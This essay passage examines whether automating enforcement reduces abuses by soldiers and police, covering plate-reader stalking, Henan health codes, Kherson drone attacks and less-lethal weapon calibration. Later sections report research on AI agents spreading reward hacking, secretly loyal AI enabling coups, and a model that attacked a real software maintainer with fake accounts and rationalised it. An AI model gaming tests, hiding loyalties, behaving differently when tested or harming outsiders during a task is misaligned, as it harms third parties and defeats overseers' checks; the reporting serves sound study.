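Restraint may cost a ruler more than it is worth to him. In the earlier example, a ruler whose forces commit 10,000 abuses a year runs a 39 per cent risk of an uprising. Suppose an inspectorate could prevent 4,000 of those abuses, reducing the risk to 26 per cent. If a third of uprisings succeed and he values his position at $1 billion, the reduction is worth about $45 million a year to him. If the inspectorate costs $50 million, he does better to leave the abuses alone, because he counts the victims' losses only as far as they threaten him.

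The political costs may be larger than the budget:

- **Investigators gain power.** Someone who can prove that a general is a thief can arrest him, blackmail him or recruit him. Stalin relied on his secret police to watch the army and the party, and had two of its chiefs shot within two years of each other.
- **Punished units may rebel.** In April 1987 Argentine officers mutinied against trials over the killings and torture of the military dictatorship. Within two months Congress passed a law that shielded most lower-ranking officers on the ground that they had followed orders. Lidow makes the same point about rebel leaders, who risk splits and mass desertion if they punish their troops.
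- **Loyal men may stop being loyal.** An officer who kills because he trusts a promise of protection like Duterte's has less reason to obey the next order once he sees a colleague in the dock.

The rulers who most need to restrain their enforcers are the first to be harmed by doing so. A secure ruler can survive a mutiny in one brigade and has time to train better officers. A ruler who expects a coup needs the support of the commanders he would have to investigate, and those commanders know he needs it.

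## Which abuses remain when machines enforce

A ruler who is afraid to investigate his commanders might try to replace their men with machines. A machine has no desire for bribes, loot, sex or revenge, and it can log everything it does, so it should commit far fewer of the abuses that come from private aims. But some of the people who run the machines will have the same aims as the soldiers did.

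### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who isn't sure whether a stranger is dangerous may shoot first to save his own life, but a robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. It need not feel fear or anger, or ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects, as the crew of an American warship may have done when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes.

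Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent of them said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

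The 10 per cent is probably too low, since it counts only those who admitted an offence. The survey is good evidence that human enforcers fall short, but it did not compare them with robots. Clearer orders from officers might also reduce abuse, and would presumably cost less than robots. A third of the marines and over a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their superiors had made it clear they must not mistreat noncombatants.

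Arkin admits that it is too early to say whether the project will succeed, and that telling fighters from civilians is among the unsolved problems. Other critics object to the project itself, and the political scientist Heather Roff summarises three of them on the blog Duck of Minerva. Peter Asaro thinks autonomous weapons would make war more inhumane, Noel Sharkey thinks a human must make the decision to kill, and Robert Sparrow thinks cheaper wars would be more frequent. All three objections could hold even though a robot would have no wish to loot.

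Arkin lists a dozen reasons why people kill civilians in war and calls these forms of thinking "alien" to artificial intelligence. The list includes revenge and profit, but also punishing a population, getting rid of an ethnic group and killing civilians because it helps to win. Those last three are usually a leader's reasons, and a machine can carry out the leader's policy without sharing them. At best, then, Arkin's argument covers the abuses that enforcers commit for their own reasons.

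### Who could still commit each abuse

The table applies this, by reasoning from incentives alone, to the abuses that soldiers and police commit now.

| Abuse | What machines could remove | Who could still commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion on the road | The officer at the barrier | Anyone who can clear a flagged vehicle or cancel a charge |
| Looting | Theft by patrols | Troops who enter after the machines, and officials who can freeze accounts |
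| Rape | Assaults during patrols and searches | Guards and interrogators |
| False denunciation | The arresting officer's own grudges | Informants, and analysts who add names to a list |
| Shooting out of fear | The enforcer's fear for his life | Commanders who want machines to fire early to protect nearby troops |
| Faked results | Murders by soldiers who want leave | Officers and contractors whose rewards depend on the number of hits |

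Rape and looting should shrink most, because they require a person to be present. Extortion is harder to remove. At an average police station in Kinshasa, 63 per cent of the bribe money changed hands on the premises. If cameras had replaced every agent in the street and nothing else had changed, those bribes would have remained. The total might have risen, since cameras could send more drivers to the station than a team of four on foot.

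Maintaining machines gives officers and contractors new ways to steal. Assad's conscripts bribed officers to send them home. A machine cannot do that, but an officer can sell its batteries, and a contractor can bill for repairs that nobody made. The ruler would again be paying for enforcers he did not have. He could check for this more easily than with men by ordering every drone into the air on the same morning, provided that the people counting them are honest.

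### Police who track their partners

American police already use a partly automated system. Flock, a private company, has more than 120,000 roadside cameras that read number plates and record 20 billion scans a month. An officer can type in a plate and see where the car has been without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

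A police chief in Georgia used license plate cameras to look up the plates of his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Police arrested him on stalking charges, but he died before a trial. If following the car in person had taken half an hour each time, doing so 600 times would have taken him 300 hours. The cameras made it much easier for him to act on a wish to control her that he already had.

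Flock's chief executive says that misuse is inevitable and that logs of officers' searches make them accountable. Forty-six officers are about 1 in 3,000 of the company's 140,000 active users, but these are only the known cases, and Common Dreams describes a newer database with more than 100. The Institute for Justice reviewed dozens of stalking cases in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* and found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them. Most came to light after victims complained, and some after reporters noticed odd patterns in public records.

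A log also records whatever reason the officer enters for a search, true or false. WRGA's *Ex-Indiana deputy charged with felony for allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026) reports that a deputy allegedly searched for his girlfriend's plate more than 2,000 times and listed the searches as city planning duties. Suppose auditors check one search in 1,000 and recognise only one in five of the improper searches they check, because the rest have plausible reasons. An officer who makes 600 improper searches for one plate then has only an 11 per cent chance of being caught. Software that flagged any plate an officer had looked up 50 times would catch him. Flock introduced a feature of this kind in April 2026, but let each police force decide whether to turn it on.

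Officers can get around such software too. The Institute for Justice lists an Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, and an Illinois chief who allegedly told subordinates to track his own ex-wife. In a case that resembles a malicious denunciation, a San Jose officer lost his job after allegedly tracking a victim of domestic violence on behalf of her abuser.

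### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, Chinese cities controlled people's movements with a health code on their phones. A red code could keep people out of public places or confine them to their homes. In 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and many found their codes had turned red. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities later said 1,317 depositors had been given red codes, and punished five officials.

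The software enforced a false entry exactly as it would have enforced a true one, so the officials didn't need to bribe or frighten anyone into enforcing it. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that Beijing judges local officials partly by whether they prevent protests, which gave these officials a motive of their own. To stop the same people without the software, they would have needed many policemen to recognise them and turn them back, and any of those policemen could have refused or told others. Automation left fewer policemen in a position to extort money, but also fewer potential witnesses to what the officials did.

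The punishments suggest that the national government did not want its health system used this way, or at least did not want the public to know. The abuse was also easy to detect, because every victim could see the red code on his own phone. An official who quietly added names to a watch list would be much harder to catch.

### Drone pilots in Kherson

In Ukraine's Kherson province, the Dnipro River separates the two armies. Since July 2024, Russian soldiers on the left bank have flown small remote-controlled drones across it and attacked civilians. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 residents and 124 videos of attacks whose locations investigators established. The pilots watched their victims through live cameras, in most cases by daylight. They struck people walking dogs, riding bicycles or waiting for buses, and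 also hit ambulances. Some waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive.

Drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured more than 2,000 along 300 kilometres of the river by October 2025, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025). The commission concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive people out and amounted to crimes against humanity. Several units under one command had used the same methods for more than a year. Russia did not answer the commission's questions, and investigators could not reach Russian-held territory to check its claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians there.

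Distance protected these pilots from their victims, so they had none of the fear that makes a soldier at a roadblock fire too soon. They could also see their targets more clearly than most soldiers can. Arkin expects safety and better sensors to make machines more restrained, but here they made deliberate killing easier. People flew these drones, whereas Arkin proposes autonomous weapons with legal limits built in, so the case does not refute him. But it shows that a ruler's forces can be safe and have good sensors and still not show restraint. An autonomous drone with orders to attack any vehicle in the "red zone", as Russian Telegram channels called the area, would presumably have killed many of the same people.

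Some of those involved also seem to have enjoyed the attacks. Telegram channels linked to the units posted the drones' footage in the style of a video game, often with music, and called the attacks hunting. One channel had more than 50,000 followers. A pilot could therefore win status by killing civilians while carrying out his commanders' policy, and the videos do not show which motive mattered more.

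Good records did not restrain the pilots either. In July 2025 their commander briefed Russia's defence minister on a system for controlling the drones under "a unified plan" and tracking their use. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine knew of no steps the authorities had taken to stop the attacks. The footage has been most useful to outside investigators, who had it only because the perpetrators or people close to them published it out of pride.

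### Vague orders and obedient machines

Giving an order to a machine may also make people more willing to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned them more. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When a machine reported for them and they only set its goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. People cheated less if they had to give the machine explicit rules. In other experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people, and the models were far more likely than the people to carry out a fully dishonest request. Warnings built into the models made them less likely to comply but usually did not stop them entirely.

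Lying about a die roll for small stakes is very different from ordering someone hurt, but the result fits what commanders already do. The Syrian official who told interrogators that "everything is allowed" did not have to say what he wanted done. An official who tells a machine to minimise disturbances can be just as vague, and may find it easier to see the result as the machine's doing.

Obedient enforcers help a ruler only when the orders come from him. In October 1989 Stasi precincts ignored an order for mass arrests that machines would probably have carried out. Machines would probably also obey a corrupt colonel who had the right password. Human enforcers sometimes refuse orders from either the ruler or the colonel, so a ruler who replaces them with enforcers that never refuse loses some protection against his own subordinates.

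### Loyalty to one person

Roff thinks autocrats would find such obedience very attractive. Rulers have always had to satisfy the people who carry out violence for them, because those people can demand more pay or withdraw their support. Obedient machines would remove that need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, goes further. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to a single person, who could then seize or keep power with hardly any human support.

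They do not expect this by default, since lawyers, legislators and engineers would press for machines that obey the law. In one of their scenarios, a government in a hurry trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, and the robots then obey some illegal orders. All of this depends on AI far more capable than existed when they wrote in April 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers.

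According to the same report, whoever builds the system could make it secretly loyal to himself rather than to the ruler, and it might pass every test before it acted on that loyalty. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can pursue it. The ruler would then have the same principal-agent problem with his engineers that he once had with his soldiers, and he is even less able to inspect the engineers' work.

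Suppose each of a ruler's 1,000 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. He can expect about 50 traitors and will almost never face 500. If he instead buys 1,000 robots from one company that has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, the average is still 50 disloyal robots, but he will have either none or 1,000. If he buys equal numbers from three such companies, the chance that a majority of his robots will turn on him falls to 0.7 per cent, but the chance that at least a third will rises to 14 per cent. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers, but notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. The comparison understates the risk of mass disloyalty in human armies, because real soldiers do not decide independently either, as Assad's army showed.

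### Aims that nobody intended

So far the machines have had only the aims that people gave them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents were instructed not to get around the test and to report a task they could not complete. Cheating included writing code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

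In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier work, and they learned that the system accepted any code that passed the tests. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any earlier work to read. The table gives results from several of the experiments, most of which used a single OpenAI model.

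| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% |
| No cheat on the earlier problem | 32% |

Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

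None of these agents was greedy or afraid of its comrades. Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted cheat may have worked as a kind of permission, and it may have shown the other agents a method. The first explanation resembles what happened in the platoons where soldiers joined in abuses because their comrades did and no officer objected. Whether or not passing the test counts as an aim, whoever set the rules had the same problem as a ruler with disobedient soldiers, because the agents broke an explicit rule and he would have had to read their code to find out.

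The results are weaker evidence about machines that use force. Every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Nor did the habit always carry over to a new problem. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one. The findings do not apply to the attacks in Kherson, because a drone with a human pilot has no shared record to learn from. They would matter more for a group of autonomous drones that learned from one another's approved strikes. If the system approved a strike whenever the target matched a description, one drone's way of stretching the description could spread to the rest, much as Colombian soldiers learned from one another what would pass as a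 dead guerrilla.

### What still needs people

Machines are now much better at watching people than at controlling them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen an authoritarian government when it is used to identify people already on file, filter posts with predictable wording or sort leads for officers to review. People still have to make the arrests. Iran's street cameras could not clear the crowds in January 2026. Drones can kill people in Kherson and frighten others into leaving, but they cannot search a house or hold a prisoner.

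A force that automates only its surveillance therefore keeps most of the opportunities for abuse. Its officers can still steal from the homes they enter, and its guards can still rape prisoners. These opportunities may even increase, because better surveillance produces more suspects. Officers who check each alert before anyone acts on it can sell their decisions, but without that check a false entry takes effect unchallenged, as it did in Henan.

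Machines could make a difference long before they replaced everyone. A reader commenting on Roff's Duck of Minerva post suggested that riot-control robots might need many remote operators, but fewer than the policemen they replaced, and that digital records would make them easier to supervise. The operators could also work unarmed in a few buildings, managed by a small number of armed loyalists, which would make a mutiny much harder. The ruler would still have to pay and watch the armed loyalists, and each of them would matter more to him than a policeman does now.

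## Setting the level of force in remote and automated weapons

A ruler with obedient operators, or with machines that need none, still has to decide how much force they should use. Soldiers decide much of this for themselves, and a frightened soldier fires sooner than a calm one. For a machine, the ruler has to specify three things in advance: whom it may act against, such as anyone carrying a weapon or anyone on a list; how likely it must be that the person is dangerous before it acts; and how much force it should use, from a warning to a lethal shot. Getting the last two right is called calibration. A launcher that fires at the right man at the right moment can still blind him if it fires too hard.

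### When to act

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a real threat. Let *A* be what it costs the ruler to harm an innocent person (a false positive) and *M* what it costs him to miss a real threat (a false negative). If he acts, his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If he does nothing, it is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the ruler loses 20 by harming an innocent person and 80 by missing a threat, the threshold is 0.2, so he should act even against some people who are probably harmless. The rule assumes that acting always stops the threat and that he loses nothing by hurting a real enemy. It also counts the victim's suffering only to the extent that it harms the ruler.

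A ruler can easily misjudge *A*, because much of it is backlash that comes later and somewhere else. Suppose he left out the relatives who stop giving information and the small chance of an uprising, and *A* is really 120. The threshold should then be 0.6, but his machines act against everyone above 0.2. For a person whose *p* is 0.4, his expected loss is 72 if they act and 32 if they do nothing. Some policemen given the same bad order would have hesitated, which might have reduced the harm. He may also misjudge *M*, because security chiefs whose budgets depend on threats have reason to exaggerate them.

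The right threshold also depends on the public mood. In the earlier illustration of uprisings, an abuse had a 1 in 4,000 chance of starting one in a tense year and no chance in other years, a third of uprisings succeeded, and the ruler valued his position at $1 billion. If his machines make few mistakes, each one costs him about $83,000 in a tense year and nothing in a calm one. If a missed threat costs $20,000, the threshold should be 0.81 in the tense year and zero in the calm one. A ruler who used the average cost of about $17,000 would set it at 0.45, which is wrong in both. The rule does little to protect people whose suffering costs the ruler nothing, since it sets the threshold at zero in those cases.

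### Ten threats among a million people

A threshold is useful only if the machine can estimate *p*, which is difficult when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99 per cent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If this means that it correctly classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of harmless people, it flags about 10 threats and about 10,000 harmless people.

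A flagged person therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a threat. By the threshold rule, the ruler should act on a flag alone only if missing a threat is about 1,000 times as bad for him as harming an innocent person. He could order officers to check each flag first, but at an hour per flag that would take one officer 1,250 eight-hour days. A denounced person is often more likely to be a threat than a flagged one, because even a spiteful informer has picked out somebody he knows something about.

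Anastasopoulos and Lian call the ruler's problem the "calibration dilemma". Lowering the system's threshold catches more opponents but also harms more innocent people, which provokes backlash, while raising it allows opponents to organise unnoticed. They expect rulers to alternate between tightening control at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening it afterwards, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

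The main example is China's "zero-covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. Some people got red health codes by mistake, with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In November 2022, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to object to. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

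The example fits the theory only in part. The health code was meant to find people exposed to a virus, not dissidents, although officials in Henan misused it against protesters. Much of the anger was about the lockdowns, which would have confined people however accurate the codes were. The economy was also suffering, so the government might have changed course just as suddenly without any software.

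Other evidence from China is also ambiguous. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of public dissent have kept rising even as digital surveillance has grown. They accept that surveillance may have prevented some protests, which nobody can count. In Xinjiang the government has combined phone tracking, biometric data and automated risk scores to control the Uyghur population, and has detained people on a huge scale without setting off an uprising that threatened its rule. A ruler who can send very large numbers of police into a region may expect so little backlash that *A* is close to zero, and then he faces little dilemma in setting the threshold.

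### Whether better AI would help

The arithmetic of rare threats depends on accuracy, although Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change it and that better AI can't remove the dilemma. The table shows how the results for the same million people change as accuracy improves.

| Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
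|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that "there's no perfect setting." This is still true in the bottom row, but a ruler who harms ten innocent people to catch ten opponents has a much smaller problem than one who harms 10,000.

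A second test can bring the same improvement if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the system runs another 99 per cent accurate test on everyone it has flagged, about 100 harmless people remain flagged, along with nearly all the threats. But a second test that uses the same phone records will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Probably no system could reach the bottom row when it has to predict disloyalty, because a man who has not yet decided to join a revolt leaves no record of his decision. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons for doubt, which seem stronger than the arithmetic and which more computing power would do little to address. People who know what the system looks for will change their behaviour, for example by leaving their phones at home. Officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerating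 threats when their superiors want vigilance.

The prospects are better when the police already have a suspect. Suppose detective work has produced a list of 100 people that includes all ten threats. The same 99 per cent accurate test flags 9.9 threats and 0.9 harmless people, so 92 per cent of the flags are correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the difference between identifying a known person and searching a population a difference in kind. Part of it is only a difference of degree, because a shorter list contains fewer harmless people to misjudge. The rest is a difference in kind, because an officer can check on the spot whether a face belongs to a particular man, whereas calling someone risky is a forecast.

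A ruler may therefore find machines quite reliable for tracking down opponents he can already name. But if his cameras compare every passer-by with photographs of ten wanted men, they are again searching a whole population, so even a small rate of false matches will send officers after many of the wrong people.

### When every machine makes the same mistake

The timing of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 automated posts, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of wrongly firing at someone. If the posts err independently, about ten people are hurt each day, and the number nearly always stays between 3 and 20. If all the posts run the same software and the errors come from one common fault, the average is still ten a day, but no one is hurt on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 posts fire on the other day.

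A thousand wrongful shootings on one afternoon would be much more dangerous to the ruler than the same number spread over 100 days. People all over the country would have the same grievance at once, and he could hardly blame a single bad officer. If it takes 100 victims in one day to start mass protests, the identical posts will start them three or four times a year and the independent posts practically never.

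One advantage of faults shared by all the posts is that engineers can find and correct them. After the first disaster the ruler can switch off every post and repair it, whereas he can never correct the separate mistakes of 1,000 policemen. He can also install each update at ten posts and wait a few weeks before sending it to the rest. That would catch a fault that appears under ordinary conditions, but not one that appears only in a rare situation, such as the first big demonstration after a software change. An opponent who discovered such a fault could also deliberately trigger it at every post.

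Human errors are not fully independent either. A rumour that protesters have guns can make a whole line of policemen fire at once. Real forces, human or automated, fall between the two cases, and no published data show where automated weapons would fall.

### How hard to act

Police often use less-lethal weapons, such as rubber bullets and tear gas, to hurt or disperse people without killing them. A milder weapon also changes the threshold. If the ruler's loss from harming an innocent person falls from 80 to 20 while his loss from missing a threat stays at 20, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, so he should use the weapon more readily. The ruler therefore needs to know how mild the weapon is. If he puts his loss from an innocent casualty at 5 when the true figure is 20, he will set the threshold at 0.2 instead of 0.5. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a medical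 review of eye injuries, suggests that underreporting the risks may lead to "prolonged and increasingly liberal use".

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 26 studies of rubber and plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. The studies covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 (3 per cent) died and 300 (15 per cent) were permanently disabled. Among the survivors, 71 per cent of injuries needed professional medical care. These percentages apply to the injured people in the studies, not to everyone hit. People with only bruises seldom go to hospital, and doctors are more likely to publish dramatic cases, so the risk per shot is probably much lower.

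How badly a projectile injures someone depends heavily on where it hits. Of 310 eye injuries in the studies, 261 (84 per cent) caused permanent blindness, while 7 of 738 injuries to the arms and legs (about 1 per cent) caused permanent disability. Injuries to the head and neck accounted for about half of the deaths.

Speed matters because a projectile of mass *m* and speed *v* carries energy of

*E* = ½*mv*².

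Raising the speed of a 40-gram projectile from 70 to 100 metres per second roughly doubles its energy, from 98 to 200 joules. Haar and colleagues found that many of these projectiles leave the barrel as fast as live ammunition. Manufacturers give them a large surface so that they slow down quickly and are less likely to pierce the skin, but this also makes their flight less predictable. They can kill at short range and may hit a bystander at long range. Some weapons may have no range at which they are both safe enough and accurate enough. A remote launcher could measure the distance and adjust the projectile's speed to it, which a policeman with a fixed-power gun cannot do, but this would not make the projectile fly straighter.

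A person's dose of tear gas depends on how concentrated the gas is and how long they breathe it. Suppose an operator fires a canister whose 30 grams of gas spread evenly through 3,000 cubic metres of street, and people get away within one minute. If an identical shot lands in a 300-cubic-metre hall and people need ten minutes to get out, the concentration is ten times as high and they breathe it for ten times as long, so their dose is 100 times as large. Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, found that injuries were more severe after long exposure and where police used larger quantities in enclosed spaces. They also found that nobody has reliably established which doses are toxic or lethal.

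That review covered 5,131 people injured by tear gas or pepper spray, of whom two died and 58 were permanently disabled. Three quarters of the injuries were minor. The share who died was nearly 70 times smaller than in the projectile studies, but this does not show that gas is that much less deadly than rubber bullets, because the gas studies included police trainees and many people who had only brief symptoms. The canisters themselves caused 231 injuries, 63 of them severe, including major head injuries and loss of sight.

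The United Nations human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) sets out rules for each type of weapon. Police should generally fire impact projectiles only at a violent individual who poses an imminent threat of injury, and should aim at the lower abdomen or legs. They should not use chemical irritants in closed spaces without adequate ventilation or a way out. The guidance also warns that firing projectiles from the air or from a height makes them more likely to hit people in the head. Remote weapons are often mounted on towers or drones, so this warning applies to them.

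### Launchers and drones in use

Security forces have used remote-controlled weapons against crowds for several years. In March 2018 Israeli drones dropped tear gas on Palestinian protesters near Gaza's border fence. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching on Delhi, and some of the farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. A drone can drop gas behind the front row of a crowd, but its pilot may not see whether people there have a way out. A canister dropped from twice the height also strikes with up to twice the energy.

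In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled launcher at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) reports that the launcher is made by the company Smart Shooter and can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint* reports that the system was still in its pilot stage and the army was considering it for "approved methods of crowd dispersal".

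By that October, two more such guns stood on a guard tower above the Al-Arub refugee camp, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). They use AI to track targets. Israel says the technology saves Israeli and Palestinian lives. That is plausible for the soldiers, who no longer have to stand within range of stones. Whether it saves Palestinian lives depends on the settings and on how often the operators fire, and there seem to be no public injury figures to check the claim against.

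Little public evidence exists about newer policing systems. In 2025 Florida funded a school trial of drones whose remote pilots could use a pepper irritant against a gunman. In the best-documented recent attacks on civilians with small drones, those in Kherson, human pilots used explosives.

Military weapons are more autonomous. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, count at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. These single-use drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it, typically without human control after launch. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about how much the machine decides. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a "human in the loop" used to imply hands-on remote control, but increasingly means a person who presses a button with little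 idea of why the machine chose its target. Such a person would do little to correct a badly set threshold.

### Why machines should be easier to tune

A ruler who wants his police to be less violent has to persuade thousands of people, through officers who may weaken the message or ignore it. With machines, he can change one number, and every post will apply it that night. He can test the new setting before anyone gets hurt, for example on recordings of past demonstrations. Logs can record what the sensors detected and how hard each shot was. If the results are bad, he can switch the machines off, as long as the radio link works. Duterte, by contrast, had to disband whole police units to suspend his anti-drug campaign.

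These advantages make experiments possible. A ruler could set the threshold at 0.4 in one district and 0.6 in a similar one, and compare the results. But his logs would leave out much of what he needs to know. A launcher can record that it fired a gas canister, but not that the canister went through a window and hurt a child. In their review of impact projectiles, Haar and colleagues point out that most countries do not legally require police to collect data on the injuries these weapons cause. The logs would also omit delays in getting treatment, which some of the studies attributed to checkpoints and fear of arrest.

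The ruler also learns little about whether his machines detain the right people. If they detain a man because he might join a riot, nobody finds out whether he would have. A harmless person and a real threat look the same in the records. Officials could count both as successes, and the ruler might conclude that a threshold was working well when it was far too low. To check, he would have to leave some flagged people alone and see what they did, which a nervous ruler would be reluctant to try.

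### When instructions do not hold

The case for machines assumes that they follow their settings. This is reasonable for a launcher that fires when a number passes a limit, but less so for AI systems that take instructions in ordinary language and decide how to carry them out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in breaking into a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting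 it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model continued the attack in every replay they observed, although when asked directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

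The explicit ban therefore worked much better than the information about harm, but not every time. With only 25 replays, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. The ban was also in the summary rather than the user's instructions, where such a rule would normally appear and a model might give it more weight. Even a 3 per cent failure rate would still alarm a ruler, because if 1,000 armed machines were ordered to hold fire, about 30 would shoot.

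The model often justified the attack by reasoning that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting this conclusion. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task. A soldier who wants to loot a house may similarly persuade himself that it belongs to a rebel. In either case, an officer or a monitoring program that reads the explanation may accept it.

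The findings also weaken the argument that a ruler can test machines before he uses them. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or only better at recognising a test. A clean test result could therefore mislead a ruler, just as policemen could by behaving well in front of an inspector.

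All of these experiments used hacking exercises, and the researchers do not claim that the results carry over to other tasks. No one has published a comparable test of an armed police robot. The risk would differ between the ruler's three settings. He can limit how hard a launcher fires with a valve that physically caps the pressure, whatever the software does. He can set a numerical danger threshold for when it fires, if its sensors give a usable estimate of danger. It is harder to control whom it fires at with a valve or a number, because an order such as "stop the attackers but leave bystanders alone" requires judgement about who is attacking, and a system capable of that judgement may also be able to find a reason to count a bystander as an attacker.

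## Who is blamed when a machine does the harm

Any machine that uses force will sometimes hurt the wrong person, and how much this harms the ruler depends largely on whom people blame. They may blame the machine instead of him. He can call a death a software fault, which sounds less wicked than murder, and disown the machine much as other rulers have disowned militias. But he may also get more of the blame if there is no officer to hold responsible. When an Indonesian police vehicle ran over a motorcycle taxi driver, the president could criticise the officers and visit the family. If no officer had been driving, people might have blamed whoever bought the vehicle and set its rules.

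### Outrage at an algorithm

Experiments on discrimination in hiring partly support the first prediction. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, analysed answers from 770 Americans who had read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that a personnel specialist had given women low ratings, and half that a self-learning algorithm had. Average outrage at the discrimination was 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and this statistically accounted for the gap.

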